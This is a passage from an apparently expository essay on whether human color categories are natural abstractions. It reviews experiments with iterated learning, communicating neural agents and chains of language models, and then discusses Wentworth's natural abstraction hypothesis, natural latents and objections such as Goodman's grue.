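If the example points to A, the probability of A is about 0.90. Each learner adopts a language at random with these probabilities. A chain that starts with B has a 71% chance of using A after one generation, 79% after two and 80% after three. The chance then stays at 80%, the probability that learners initially assign to A. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that chains of learners who share the same expectations converge in this way under certain conditions.

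Real learners may not meet those conditions. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* describes work by Simon Kirby and colleagues in which transmission turned weak biases into strong universal patterns. A chain therefore shows the direction of a bias more reliably than its strength. It also doesn't show whether the bias comes from the learner's color vision, a general preference for simple categories, a language the learner already knows, or something else.

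Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, ran such chains with people. They ran twenty chains of thirteen generations, four for each vocabulary size from two to six made-up words. The systems started out random, then became more regular and came to resemble those in the World Color Survey. The participants never had to communicate about a color, so the systems could not have improved by keeping the words that worked best in communication.

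However, the participants already had color words of their own, so we can't use these chains to separate the influence of human vision from that of their existing vocabulary.

### Communication and teaching together

Carlsson and colleagues tested both processes with the same small neural networks. In each generation, a new speaker learned from 300 color-word pairs produced by the previous speaker, and a new listener learned from the new speaker. The two then improved together by playing Kågebäck and colleagues' game. Afterward, the speaker labeled a new sample of colors for the next generation. The researchers ran this simulation 100 times for each vocabulary size from 3 to 10 words, and another 100 times with 100 words available.

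They also ran each process on its own. Communication alone produced informative languages, many of them more complex than any in the WCS. Iterated learning alone produced languages that were efficient but often too simple, and about 6% of them collapsed into a single category. With both processes, every language fell within the complexity range of the WCS, even when 100 words were available. The median efficiency loss was 0.07 bits.

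The combination also moved languages toward human ones. In runs that the researchers started from the random systems that were efficient but unlike any WCS language, the average distance to the nearest WCS language fell from 0.38 to 0.25. Carlsson and colleagues had counted systems at 0.29 or above as clearly different, so the typical result moderately resembled a human language. However, about 7% of the four-word languages belonged to a group that typically had separate blue and green terms but no clear term for dark colors, a pattern absent from the WCS.

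The agents had human help in addition to learning and communication. Besides CIELAB, they received colors in proportions that Zaslavsky and colleagues had inferred from human naming data. The frequency of each color could therefore have given the agents some information about human color words. Repeating the combined simulation with all colors equally common would show how much this matters.

Mycal Tucker and colleagues (2022) instead trained agents for efficiency directly, using an objective based on the IB model. According to Carlsson and colleagues, the resulting languages were nearly optimal and similar to those in the WCS. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) took its color coordinates, color frequencies and noise level from Zaslavsky and colleagues' work.

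### Agents that begin with English

Agents that have learned human categories can also move away from them as they communicate. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, first trained networks on about 12,400 English color names from a game between people. In that game, one player described a target color so that the other could pick it out from two alternatives. The networks then played the same kind of game with each other, without learning from any more human answers.

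As the networks played together, their success rate rose from 87% to 94%, but a word's typical color went from about 10 CIELAB units away from the human one to about 40. The words also came to cover scattered patches of color. Zhang and colleagues measured this scatter using convexity, the share of the colors inside a category's outer boundary that belong to it. Convexity fell from 0.60 to 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the people in the original game.

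Zhang and colleagues suspected that a speaker and listener who only play with each other can settle on private meanings, so they gave the speaker 30 listeners in turn, which raised convexity to 0.31. They also repeated examples of rare color words in the initial training until each word had at least 100 examples. With both changes, convexity was 0.37 and the speaker used about 30 words. It used 22 with the extra listeners alone, while people used 49. The researchers consider the combination of changes the best overall balance.

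The match was still poor in one important respect, because typical colors remained about 38 units from the human ones. The extra listeners made categories more compact but not more like human ones, and when the repeated examples were removed, the extra listeners increased the distance to 49 units. Each listener also got only one-thirtieth of the playing time, which may itself have discouraged elaborate vocabularies. These agents never taught new learners, so the study does not conflict with Carlsson and colleagues' finding that teaching and communication work well together.

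### Chains of language models

Imel and Zaslavsky repeated Xu and colleagues' experiment with language models in place of people. A model received a list of chips, each written as three sRGB values between 0 and 1 and paired with a made-up word such as "Tovo" or "Feglu". The prompt labeled the numbers "Features" and never mentioned color. The list contained six examples for each word the model could use, so a two-word chain started with 12 examples and a six-word chain with 36.

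The model then labeled all 330 chips, one at a time in random order. Each prompt repeated the full list of examples and added the model's ten most recent answers, as a rough substitute for a person's short-term memory. A random sample of the answers became the list for the next generation. Each chain ran for up to thirteen generations, stopping early if the model used a single word for every chip two generations in a row. For two to six words, the chains started from the same random examples as the chains with human participants. The researchers added a condition with 14 words, and therefore 84 examples, to compare the results with English.

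The full experiment used four models that had done well at naming colors in English: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Over the generations, all four models' systems became more efficient and more like both human languages and the optimal IB systems. They came near the theoretical limit after about four generations, roughly as fast as the human chains. Many chains first became more complex as they approached the limit and then slowly simplified while staying close to it.

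Gemini's final systems covered about the same range of complexity as the WCS languages and the human chains, while those of the other three models were all at the simple end. The number of words allowed accounts for part of this range, because two words can carry at most 1 bit and six words at most 2.6 bits. But all four models had the same word limits, and only Gemini's systems used the full range those limits allowed.

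The 14-word condition was too hard for most of the models. Before each round of labeling, the researchers checked whether a model could repeat the labels in its list. The models got about 80% or more right in the other conditions, but only Gemini sometimes reached that level in the 14-word condition, which had 84 examples. Most of the others immediately produced very simple systems. Four smaller models did worse, even with two to six words. Of their 20 chains, 19 ended with a single word for all colors and the other ended with two words. All these models are now dated, so the failures may reflect the limits of an earlier generation more than those of language models in general.

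The rotation test split the models in a similar way. Rotating Gemini's final systems around the hue circle made them significantly less efficient and less like human languages, but the results for the other three models were less conclusive. Gemini's systems also scored better than the human chains on both measures.

Imel and Zaslavsky also compared the models with a simple program that gave each chip the label of the nearest example in sRGB. They ran this comparison only with 14 words. Gemini did better than the program on every measure, while the leading open models did worse. The program always produces compact categories, so Gemini must have been doing more than keeping neighboring colors together.

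### Did the models know they were looking at colors?

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that Gemini has a human-like bias toward efficient categories that goes beyond imitating its training data. The made-up words rule out the simplest kind of imitation, since no web page calls a red chip "Tovo". But a model could recognize the numbers as colors and sort them using what it already knows about color. Screen colors are commonly written as three numbers between 0 and 1, so a list of dozens of such triples is a strong hint that they represent colors.

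The study's test outside color makes this worry more serious. The researchers gave Gemini 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. Gemini had difficulty with the circles when they were described as pairs of numbers. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that, unlike with color, probably no text online connects such numbers with anything visible. If that is why Gemini had difficulty, the color chains probably worked because the model could connect their numbers with visible colors.

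When Gemini saw pictures of the circles instead, its four categories did become more compact over the generations, dividing the circles by both size and angle. This suggests a general tendency to form orderly categories that does not depend on color words. But the evidence is preliminary. It comes from one model with one vocabulary size, and the researchers did not measure whether the categories were efficient.

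Other evidence is mixed. In the English naming study, these models did well with three unlabeled numbers, but the prompt asked for a color, and the hint that helped Olmo suggests that not every model automatically recognizes such numbers as colors. The nearest-example program shows that a learner can partly succeed using only distances between the numbers. The part of Gemini's performance that knowledge of color could most easily explain is its advantage over that program.

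A simple control would be to swap the first and third numbers in every chip's code, which turns the code for orange into a code for blue but leaves all the distances between chips unchanged. A model that treats the codes as plain numbers should form the same categories as before, but if it interprets them as screen colors, its boundaries should shift to fit the new colors.

In Carlsson and colleagues' simulations, iterated learning without communication tended to make languages too simple, yet Gemini maintained complex ones with far fewer examples per generation. This may be because Gemini learns unusually well from examples in a prompt, so less is lost at each step. It may instead be because Gemini had already absorbed human color categories, which people developed while communicating. The human participants also knew these categories, but Carlsson and colleagues' networks started without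 them. Knowing human color words is not enough, since Llama, Gemma and Qwen knew them and still drifted toward simple systems.

### What each experiment took from people

None of these experiments used colors measured by a sensor unlike the human eye. They differ in what else they took from people, as the table shows. The simulations with the fewest human inputs are the best tests of whether artificial learners arrive at human categories independently. Among the neural agents, those given only CIELAB matched human categories rather poorly.

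| Experiment | Color space or vision | How often colors appear | Human color words | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baronchelli and colleagues; Loreto and colleagues | Human just noticeable differences | No human data | None | None |
| Kågebäck and colleagues | CIELAB, also used for rewards | All equal | None | None |
| Chaabouni and colleagues | CIELAB | All equal in the main experiment | None | None |
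| Carlsson and colleagues | CIELAB, also used for rewards | Inferred from human color naming | Only through the frequencies | None |
| Tucker and colleagues | CIELAB, with noise based on human perception | Inferred from human color naming | Only through the frequencies | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIELAB | Mix of easy and hard choices copied from a human game | About 12,400 English answers | None |
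| Imel and Zaslavsky | sRGB | All equal | None in the prompts | Vast pretraining text, including color names |
| Xu and colleagues' human chains | Human eyes | Participants' own experience | Participants' own languages | Participants' own reading |

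## Whether a color category is a natural abstraction

Comparing an artificial learner's color categories with human ones tests the natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH) only if the hypothesis applies to color categories. Its proponents mean it to cover temperature and probably trees. "Red" is a harder case, because the category depends on which colors exist, which of them look alike to an observer, and where a community of speakers sets the category's boundary.

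### Three claims in one hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH) comes from John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on its implications, splits it into three claims. The first is that the physical world allows short summaries, because only a tiny part of the information in a full description of a thing matters far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but an engineer mainly needs its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the machine will do. The second claim is that people use these summaries as their everyday concepts. The third is that a wide variety of other minds will converge on them.

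One of these claims can be false while the others are true. If every machine formed the same color categories, but those categories differed from people's, the first and third claims could be true and the second false.

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Wentworth divides the hypothesis differently. The first two parts are convergence and human use. The third, which explains them, is that natural abstractions consist mostly of information that is relevant at a distance. Wentworth has proved the telephone theorem for worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbors. In such a world, information stays relevant over a long distance only if almost none of it is lost at any step.

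A painted surface fits this description well. The exact positions of the pigment molecules make no difference to someone across the room, but the share of light that the surface reflects at each wavelength does. Reducing the molecular detail to this curve over wavelengths is a good example of what Wentworth has in mind. Getting from the curve to a color category takes two more reductions. The eye reduces the reflected light to three numbers, and language reduces those numbers to a word. The dispute about color is over how much these last two reductions are determined by the world rather than by the observer.

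*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* credits John Maxwell with distinguishing two versions of the hypothesis. The "unique" version holds that there is one definitive set of abstractions for everyone to find, while the "useful" version holds that there are several workable sets, few enough that a machine has a good chance of finding ours. Languages with three color terms and languages with eleven cannot both have the one definitive set, so color naming fits only the useful version, unless some languages' categories are not natural.

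One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an introduction to the research project, cites cultural differences over the color blue as a reason to think the strong version of the hypothesis is false. A respondent in the same discussion accepts that people use different abstractions according to their needs; for example, islanders near the equator may never need the concept of snow. The respondent adds that the available abstractions form a roughly discrete set. One person's concept of snow might be coarser or finer than another's, but two natural concepts of snow could not differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

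Color is an awkward case for this claim because moving the border between green and blue by one chip gives a category that is nearly the same and works nearly as well. A defender could answer that the abstraction is the cluster, not its edge. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* makes this point about definitions in general, arguing that no box drawn around a bell-shaped cluster of points will contain them all, but the cluster's average and spread still describe it exactly. On this view, the candidates for natural abstractions in color are the centers of the categories, which vary less across languages than the boundaries do.

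### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a mathematical version of the idea. A latent is a variable that a mind does not observe directly but includes in its model of the world to explain what it does observe. They call a latent natural, relative to a set of observations, if it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation. Once an observer knows the latent, the observations carry no further information about one another. For a latent Λ and two observations X₁ and X₂,

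I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0,

where I is the mutual information that remains when Λ is known. For example, the rolls of a loaded die are related only through the way it is loaded. Someone who already knows the odds of each face learns nothing about the next roll from the last one.

The second is redundancy. Each observation is enough by itself to work out the latent:

H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0,

where H is the remaining uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with color. If the observations are small patches of a picture of a bicycle, the bicycle's color is redundant to the extent that any one patch reveals it. They use the bicycle to explain redundancy only, and its color would probably fail the mediation test. The patches also share other things, such as how brightly the sun was shining, which knowing the color would not account for.

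Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. In a gas at equilibrium, an observer can determine the temperature from any reasonably large chunk. Once the observer knows the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about the state of another chunk far away. A natural latent therefore contains all the information the observations share and nothing else.

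Many sets of observations have no natural latent. A single roll of the loaded die, for example, reveals very little about the odds. Wentworth and Lorell therefore group 1,000 rolls into two observations of 500 each, since either half gives roughly the same estimate of the odds. Most interesting cases are also approximate, and the remaining mutual information and uncertainty, both in bits, measure how far a latent is from meeting the conditions exactly.

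### When one mind's concept carries over to another

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different models of the same world. It assumes that they can agree on how to divide part of the world into at least two observations, and that they make the same predictions about those observations. It also assumes that each agent's latent satisfies mediation, meaning that it fully explains how the observations are related. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then calculate the value of Alice's.

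One half of the proof follows from the two definitions. Once Bob's latent is known, the observations share no further information, so his latent must contain everything they share. If each observation determines Alice's latent, then her latent is part of what they share, and Bob's latent determines it. For the other half, suppose Bob uses the first observation, X₁, as his latent. The assumptions allow this because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee then holds only if X₁ alone determines her latent. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ must determine it too.

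The theorem also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, and knowing the second answer leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines Carol's answer to within about 0.12 bits.

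The guarantee means only that Bob's model contains enough information to calculate Alice's concept. Bob may have no word for it and may never think in those terms. Wentworth and Lorell do, however, give informal reasons why many minds would use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the observations are related, which suits a mind with limited memory. It is also the largest summary that any one observation can supply, which helps when information is missing.

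### Four shades, three ways to pair them

The theorem is not specifically about categories. What follows applies it to color categories as an illustration and is not a published result.

Suppose every object is light red, dark red, light blue or dark blue, with equal probability, and every patch of an object has the same shade. The exact shade is a natural latent because any patch reveals it, and once an observer knows it, other patches add no information.

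Any patch also reveals whether the object is red or blue. But this category does not satisfy mediation. An observer who knows only that an object is red cannot tell whether its patches are light or dark, and looking at one patch would reveal this for all the others. Given the category, the patches still share 1 bit of information.

The shades can be divided into pairs in two other ways. One separates light from dark, and the other is crosswise, putting light red with dark blue and dark red with light blue. Each division can be worked out from any patch, and each leaves 1 bit unexplained. Bob's latent, whatever it is, determines all three divisions. The theorem therefore guarantees that Bob could express "red", but it guarantees the same for the crosswise category, so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary division to the crosswise one.

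Unequal frequencies change this. Let 95% of red objects be light red and 95% of blue objects be dark blue. Someone who knows that an object is red can now guess its shade fairly safely, and the information left unexplained falls to

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

The crosswise division still leaves 1 bit, because it puts the two common shades in the same category. Clustering in the world can therefore favor an ordinary category over an odd one. But it doesn't single out red and blue, since dividing light from dark also leaves 0.29 bits. If the common shades had been light red and light blue, the crosswise division would have done as well as the ordinary one.

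Frequencies are not enough because the calculation treats the four shades as labels, so light red is no more similar to dark red than to dark blue. Similarity can enter the calculation if the patches of an object vary. Suppose all four shades are equally common again, but each patch has a 10% chance of showing the other shade of the same hue, as might happen when part of an object is in shadow. The table compares the three situations. The last column gives the uncertainty about each latent after seeing one patch when the lighting is uneven. This uncertainty is zero in the other two situations.

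| Latent | Unexplained, equal shades | Unexplained, two common shades | Unexplained, uneven lighting | Uncertainty from one patch, uneven lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Red or blue | 1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Light or dark | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Crosswise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |

With uneven lighting, the ordinary category is clearly the best of the three pairings. It leaves the least unexplained, and anyone can identify it with certainty from any single patch, so Bob's latent must determine it exactly. This is not guaranteed for the other two pairings. If Bob remembers only one patch, which the theorem allows, he knows whether the object is red but has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1, about which crosswise category it belongs to.

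If the lightness of each patch were completely random, "red or blue" would be an exact natural latent, because the patches would share only their hue. The ordinary category is the better abstraction in this example because the patches of an object vary more within a hue than between hues. The information bottleneck model favors compact categories for a similar reason, though in that model the uncertainty is in the speaker's mind rather than in the objects.

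If lighting varied differently, different categories would work best. Under lights that kept shifting between reddish and bluish without dimming, the best division would be between light and dark. Real shadows change lightness more than hue, so they preserve the distinction between red and blue better than the one between orange and brown. In deep enough shadow, an orange object has patches that would match a brown chip.

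### Goodman's problem

The crosswise category resembles the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which is different from the combined green and blue category of the same name found in many languages. In Goodman's sense, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence seems to support both descriptions equally, yet people expect emeralds first examined after the date to be green.

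Goodman argued that "grue" can't be called artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and a companion word, "bleen", for the reverse combination would have to mention the date to define "green".

The four shades have the same symmetry. If A means light red and dark blue, and B means dark red and light blue, an English speaker would define A as "light and red, or dark and blue". Someone who started with the words "light", "dark", "A" and "B" would define red as "light and A, or dark and B". The two definitions are equally complicated, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer red to A.

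Uneven lighting gives a reason that does not depend on the starting vocabulary. Two patches of the same object always give the same result for whether it is red, but sometimes give different results for whether it is A. Someone who thinks in terms of A and B would find this too, because it is a fact about the objects.

It does not solve Goodman's original puzzle, however. No observation made before the date can distinguish green emeralds from grue ones, and the theorem applies only to agents who already make the same predictions. If Alice expects future emeralds to be green and Bob expects them to be blue, they don't meet that condition. Natural latents can help explain why agents who make the same predictions would group things the same way, but not why their predictions agree.

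Filan mentions a comparable oddity among objects, a composite of random bits of Jupiter, Mars and Wentworth's hat. By the standard of natural latents, this composite is a poor abstraction because its pieces share almost nothing that a latent could explain.

### Whether clusters depend on coordinates

Another objection comes from a commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay suggesting that minds often share abstractions because they learn under similar pressures, and not necessarily because the abstractions are built into the world. The commenter argued that things form a cluster only relative to some set of dimensions, and used color as the example. Colors that are close together in RGB coordinates are often far apart in HSL, which describes the same screen colors by hue, saturation and lightness. A natural cluster would therefore require a natural choice of coordinates, and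 nobody has shown that there is one.

The colors with RGB codes (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both look black, and their codes are almost identical on a scale that runs to 255. In HSL, both are 100% saturated, and their hues are as far apart as those of pure red and pure blue. A program that grouped colors by hue and saturation would separate them.

The answer given in that discussion is that research on natural abstractions uses information theory, which doesn't depend on coordinates. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible change of code:

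I(f(X₁); g(X₂)) = I(X₁;X₂), if f and g are reversible.

The numbers in the table would stay the same if the four shades had different names or positions in color space. The reply gives the example of dots drawn from two bell-shaped distributions and then moved by a smooth, reversible distortion that leaves no visible clusters. The shortest description of the dots still involves two sources, and one can use it to guess fairly well which source each dot came from.

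This answer is incomplete when there is only one observation of each thing. Suppose a sensor gives one number per object, and the numbers form two humps. Stretching the scale where the numbers are crowded and squeezing it where they are sparse can spread them perfectly evenly. This change is reversible, but it removes the clusters. A description that mentioned two sources would then also have to mention the stretching, and whether it was still the shortest would depend on the language used to write it, which is Goodman's problem again.

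Two observations of each object make the answer much stronger. If both patches of an object always come from the same hump, no reversible change of scale can remove the relation between them. Information theory therefore doesn't need special coordinates, because it relies on relations between observations. The objector could still ask what makes one choice of observations better than another, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on one. Patches of a single object seem a fairly uncontroversial choice.

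The objection applies more strongly to studies of color naming, even those that use information theory. The information bottleneck model derives the speaker's uncertainty about a color from distances in CIELAB, so that uncertainty depends on the choice of coordinates, although the measure of information does not.

### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

Unlike the change from RGB to HSL, converting a color picture to black and white is irreversible. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the natural abstraction hypothesis, describes two systems that explore the same world with the same goals, one through a color camera and the other through a black-and-white camera that is otherwise identical. If only the first developed a concept of blue, few people would count this against the hypothesis, since the cause is obviously the camera. The essay concludes that the hypothesis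 must rest on an unstated assumption that minds have similar senses.

If light red and light blue are equally bright in the four-shade world, and dark red and dark blue are too, a black-and-white camera has only two possible readings. "Red or blue" cannot be recovered from them, but "light or dark", which left 1 bit unexplained for an observer with color vision, becomes an exact natural latent. Whether a category counts as natural therefore depends on the observations, and what people can observe depends on their cones.

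Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, discussed a similar point with Wentworth, using the example of a gas. Pressure is one way to group the gas's possible states. Somebody who cared only about one particle's position would want a different grouping, because pressure would seem not to help. Wentworth answered that observers can't choose any grouping they like, because their instruments limit which states they can tell apart. The particles move chaotically, so without extremely precise measurements, nobody can predict where a particle will be much later any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow. Soto replied that the best summary must then depend on the observer's senses, and Wentworth agreed.

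Wentworth does not think this weakens the hypothesis much, because capable agents can extend their senses. A reply to *Abstractions are not Natural* makes the same argument. People cannot see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human abilities grew. According to the reply, minds with different senses can still converge, though the more their senses differ, the more capable they need to be.

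This answer works well for wavelength but less well for color categories. A clever machine with a black-and-white camera could learn that surfaces reflect some wavelengths more than others by putting colored filters over the lens and comparing the pictures. Its concept of wavelength would then be like the concept physicists have of infrared. But learning about infrared did not give people the categories that an animal sensitive to infrared might use. Likewise, the machine could learn all about wavelengths and still have no reason to put the border between green and blue where people do.

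Goals raise a similar problem. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. One player scores by making the top half black and the bottom half white, the other by making the middle black and the rim white. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "middle" and "rim". The essay therefore adds similar goals to its list of conditions, along with similar environments, constraints and selection pressures. It warns that with enough such conditions, the hypothesis would amount to little more than the claim that identical minds form identical concepts.

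The reply rejects most of these conditions. It requires mostly the same environment, but not the same goals or constraints. If agents that differed in those failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. The reply adds the condition that agents must be highly capable across many kinds of task, because narrower agents may use only some of the natural abstractions. In Soto's conversation, Wentworth argues that general ability should help because, in a game whose winning conditions become known only near the end, a player does best to learn whatever is likely to be useful for many goals.

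The condition about general ability makes existing color experiments harder to use as evidence. Akbarinia's 24 networks, which differed only in their task, often disagreed about which category a chip belonged to. This looks like the kind of failure the reply describes, but a defender could dismiss the result because each network could do only one narrow task. The defender would then also have to discount narrow networks that agree with people.

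### Speakers as part of the environment

How people use color words is also a fact about the world, and a machine may need to know it. A commenter on the game with 36 squares points out that if both players used the same board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* says more generally that an unnatural concept can become natural if enough influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict events far away.

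Under the definition of a natural latent, a color naming system can qualify even if nothing about colored objects favors its boundaries. Suppose two large groups of English speakers each name all 330 chips. As with the two halves of the 1,000 die rolls, either group is enough to estimate how often English speakers use each word for each chip. Once a machine has these proportions, one group's answers barely help it predict the other's. The English color naming system is therefore approximately a natural latent over groups of English speakers. Learning it would help a language model predict English text, but a model trained on the writing of people who used the crosswise categories A and B would benefit from learning those instead.

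## From agreement about color to the natural abstraction hypothesis

Since a machine has reason to learn whatever color words people use, agreement about color supports the natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH) only if it comes from something other than human speakers. The supporting argument runs as follows:

1. Human color categories recur across unrelated cultures.
2. Machines form similar categories.
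3. The machines did not copy the similarity from human data.
4. Human-specific inputs that the machines share with people do not explain it.
5. Therefore, the categories reflect structure that many kinds of mind would find.

The claim that color categories recur is well supported for average focal colors and less so for boundaries. The claim that machines share these categories is true of some machines. Gemini 2.0 came close to the English map, and an object-recognition network's color boundaries were much like those of ten human participants. But Kågebäck and colleagues' agents, whose only information about color came from CIELAB, matched human languages less closely than a simple grouping program did.

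The main difficulty is that the machines that agree best with people about color are also the most likely to have copied human categories. No experiment has yet found close agreement between people and a system that clearly had no access to those categories.

### What a model could copy from text

In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate how strongly colors go with various concepts, then used the ratings to choose colors for charts. People could interpret these colors, in some cases better than colors chosen from human ratings. The researchers conclude that web-scale data contain enough information to learn such associations. If so, the data probably also contain enough to learn which shades people call red. Copying from the data could therefore explain why models and people agree about color,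 though this does not prove that it does.

Even with the made-up words in Imel and Zaslavsky's experiment, a model could have copied human categories by learning the category red from text and then attaching a new label to it.

A stronger test would train small models from scratch on color codes paired with names, using the real English map for some models and a rotated copy for others. If the models learned both maps equally well, their categories would follow the text. If they learned the real map faster, or if models trained on the rotated map drifted toward the real one, something besides copying would favor the human categories. A general preference for compact categories could not produce this result, since the rotated map is nearly as compact.

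### Human vision in the inputs

Removing all the color words would still leave human vision in the inputs, because color codes depend on the CIE's standard observer, which reduces a spectrum to three numbers:

X = Σ E(λ) x̄(λ), Y = Σ E(λ) ȳ(λ), Z = Σ E(λ) z̄(λ)

Here E(λ) is the power at wavelength λ, and x̄, ȳ and z̄ set how much each wavelength contributes. *Color technology*, a textbook chapter on digital imaging, explains that the CIE chose ȳ to match the eye's sensitivity to brightness.

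An instrument that measures a spectrum every 10 nanometers from 400 to 700 produces 31 numbers. The standard observer reduces them to three. That leaves 28 independent ways to change the spectrum without changing those three numbers.

CIELAB then adjusts the spacing to suit human judgments. Except for very dark colors, its lightness coordinate is

L\* = 116 × ∛(Y/Yₙ) − 16,

where Yₙ is the value for a reference white. A grey that reflects 18% as much light as the white has an L\* of about 50, halfway up the scale, which is roughly where people see the midpoint between black and white. The sRGB code also comes from X, Y and Z, through a fixed matrix and a brightness curve. According to *Color technology*, this curve resembles human vision partly by accident, because it reproduces the behavior of old cathode-ray tubes.

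Human vision also shapes photographs, including those Huh and colleagues used to recover something like CIELAB. Horizon Lab's *Exploring Camera Color Space and Color Correction* compares a camera's sensitivity to each wavelength with that of the cones and finds roughly similar curves, though those of the L and M cones overlap much more than those of the camera's red and green filters. Image compression then discards some fine color detail because the eye sees it poorly.

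These shared inputs explain part of the agreement, since grouping the chips by similarity in CIELAB was enough to produce moderately human-like maps. Carlsson and colleagues' agents came closer to human languages, but they also received color frequencies inferred from human naming.

A defender could reply that human eyes evolved to pick up useful information about the world, so building them into the inputs adds real structure and not just a human quirk. This reply has some merit, but animals with quite different eyes evolved in the same world, so the world alone did not determine ours.

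Witzel and colleagues provide the best evidence that human inputs are unnecessary. They calculated that singular surfaces still matched focal colors when the sensors were very different. However, their study did not train a machine. A proper test would give a capable learner filters unlike human cones, let it observe natural surfaces under changing light without captions, and then show it the Munsell chips.

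### Two kinds of mind are not many

Even if all the premises were true, people and neural networks would be only two kinds of mind. Agreement among many networks adds less evidence than it seems to, because the networks have so much in common; ten language models that agree about red may be little better evidence than one. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models, with random parameters, represented their inputs more similarly than trained ones. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the models' shared design. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to this design and to the shared statistics of language, rather than to a common model of reality.

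How much agreement researchers find also depends on how they measure it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the platonic representation hypothesis concerns the overall structure of representations, while the evidence for it comes from neighbor overlap. Neighbor overlap measures only whether each item has the same nearest neighbors in two systems.

A rival hypothesis claims that networks converge only in local neighborhoods. After its supporters calibrated the scores, neighbor overlap still grew with model size, but most of the growth in centered kernel alignment, which compares all the distances, disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that the calibration itself can cause this loss when it uses each model's highest-scoring layer. Whether networks converge in their overall structure therefore remains open.

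A machine that arranged hues by wavelength would put orange between red and yellow, as people do. But it would put violet as far as possible from red, although the two look fairly similar to people. Its neighbor overlap with people would be almost perfect, even though it arranged hues in a line and people arrange them in a circle.

### The argument that color categories are not natural

The opposing argument starts from disagreement:

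1. If color categories were natural abstractions, different minds that observe colors would converge on them.
2. Languages divide colors differently.
3. Macaques see colors much as people do but appear to have no shared color categories.
4. Some AI models diverge from people and from one another.
5. Therefore, color categories are not natural abstractions.

Defenders can answer that the NAH concerns concepts, not words, so people can use different color vocabularies and still share the same concepts. This is true, but it also weakens the argument for the NAH, because most of the evidence that color categories recur comes from naming. If naming is poor evidence that concepts differ, it is also poor evidence that they match. The answer also doesn't help with macaques, which have no words.

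Defenders can respond to the cases of macaques and weak models by citing the condition that minds must be generally capable. In the discussion of *Abstractions are not Natural*, one defender explains that an agent can avoid natural abstractions by modeling everything in detail, which is accurate but takes an extreme amount of computation, or by using abstractions that don't fit the world, which leads to mistakes. To reason both correctly and efficiently, it has to use natural abstractions. Another commenter cites deafblind people who learn to understand speech by touch as evidence that general intelligence can compensate for a missing sense.

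However, speakers of every language are generally capable, and their color categories still differ. Defenders also need a measure of capability that does not depend on agreement with people. Otherwise, they can dismiss any model that disagrees as too weak. Size is not a reliable measure, since Llama 3.3 70B matched English poorly. Training on more text may improve a model's general ability, but it also gives the model more examples of human color naming to copy.

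Another reply is that the natural abstraction is color space, not the way people divide it. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* makes the same point about length. Distance is a natural abstraction, but the meter is not, since other cultures measured in cubits or stadia. If history ran again, people might choose different units, but they would still find trees taller than grass. On this view, "green" is like the meter, and similarity between colors is like distance.

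This is the most convincing of the replies, but it means that agreement about categories would no longer support the hypothesis. The evidence about similarity is weaker, since the distances between colors inside networks often match human ones only modestly. It is also unclear whose color space is the natural one, because an animal with four types of cone could need a fourth dimension. Observers with different kinds of color vision could share the curve of how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength, but that curve is very different from what people mean by "green".

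The opposing argument therefore counts against a single natural set of color categories, but not against the idea that something about color is natural.

### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, the May 2026 essay behind the earlier dispute about coordinates, offers an explanation that needs no natural categories. It compares learning with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. The shape also depended on having a spine. Squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same water but have no spine, look nothing like sharks.

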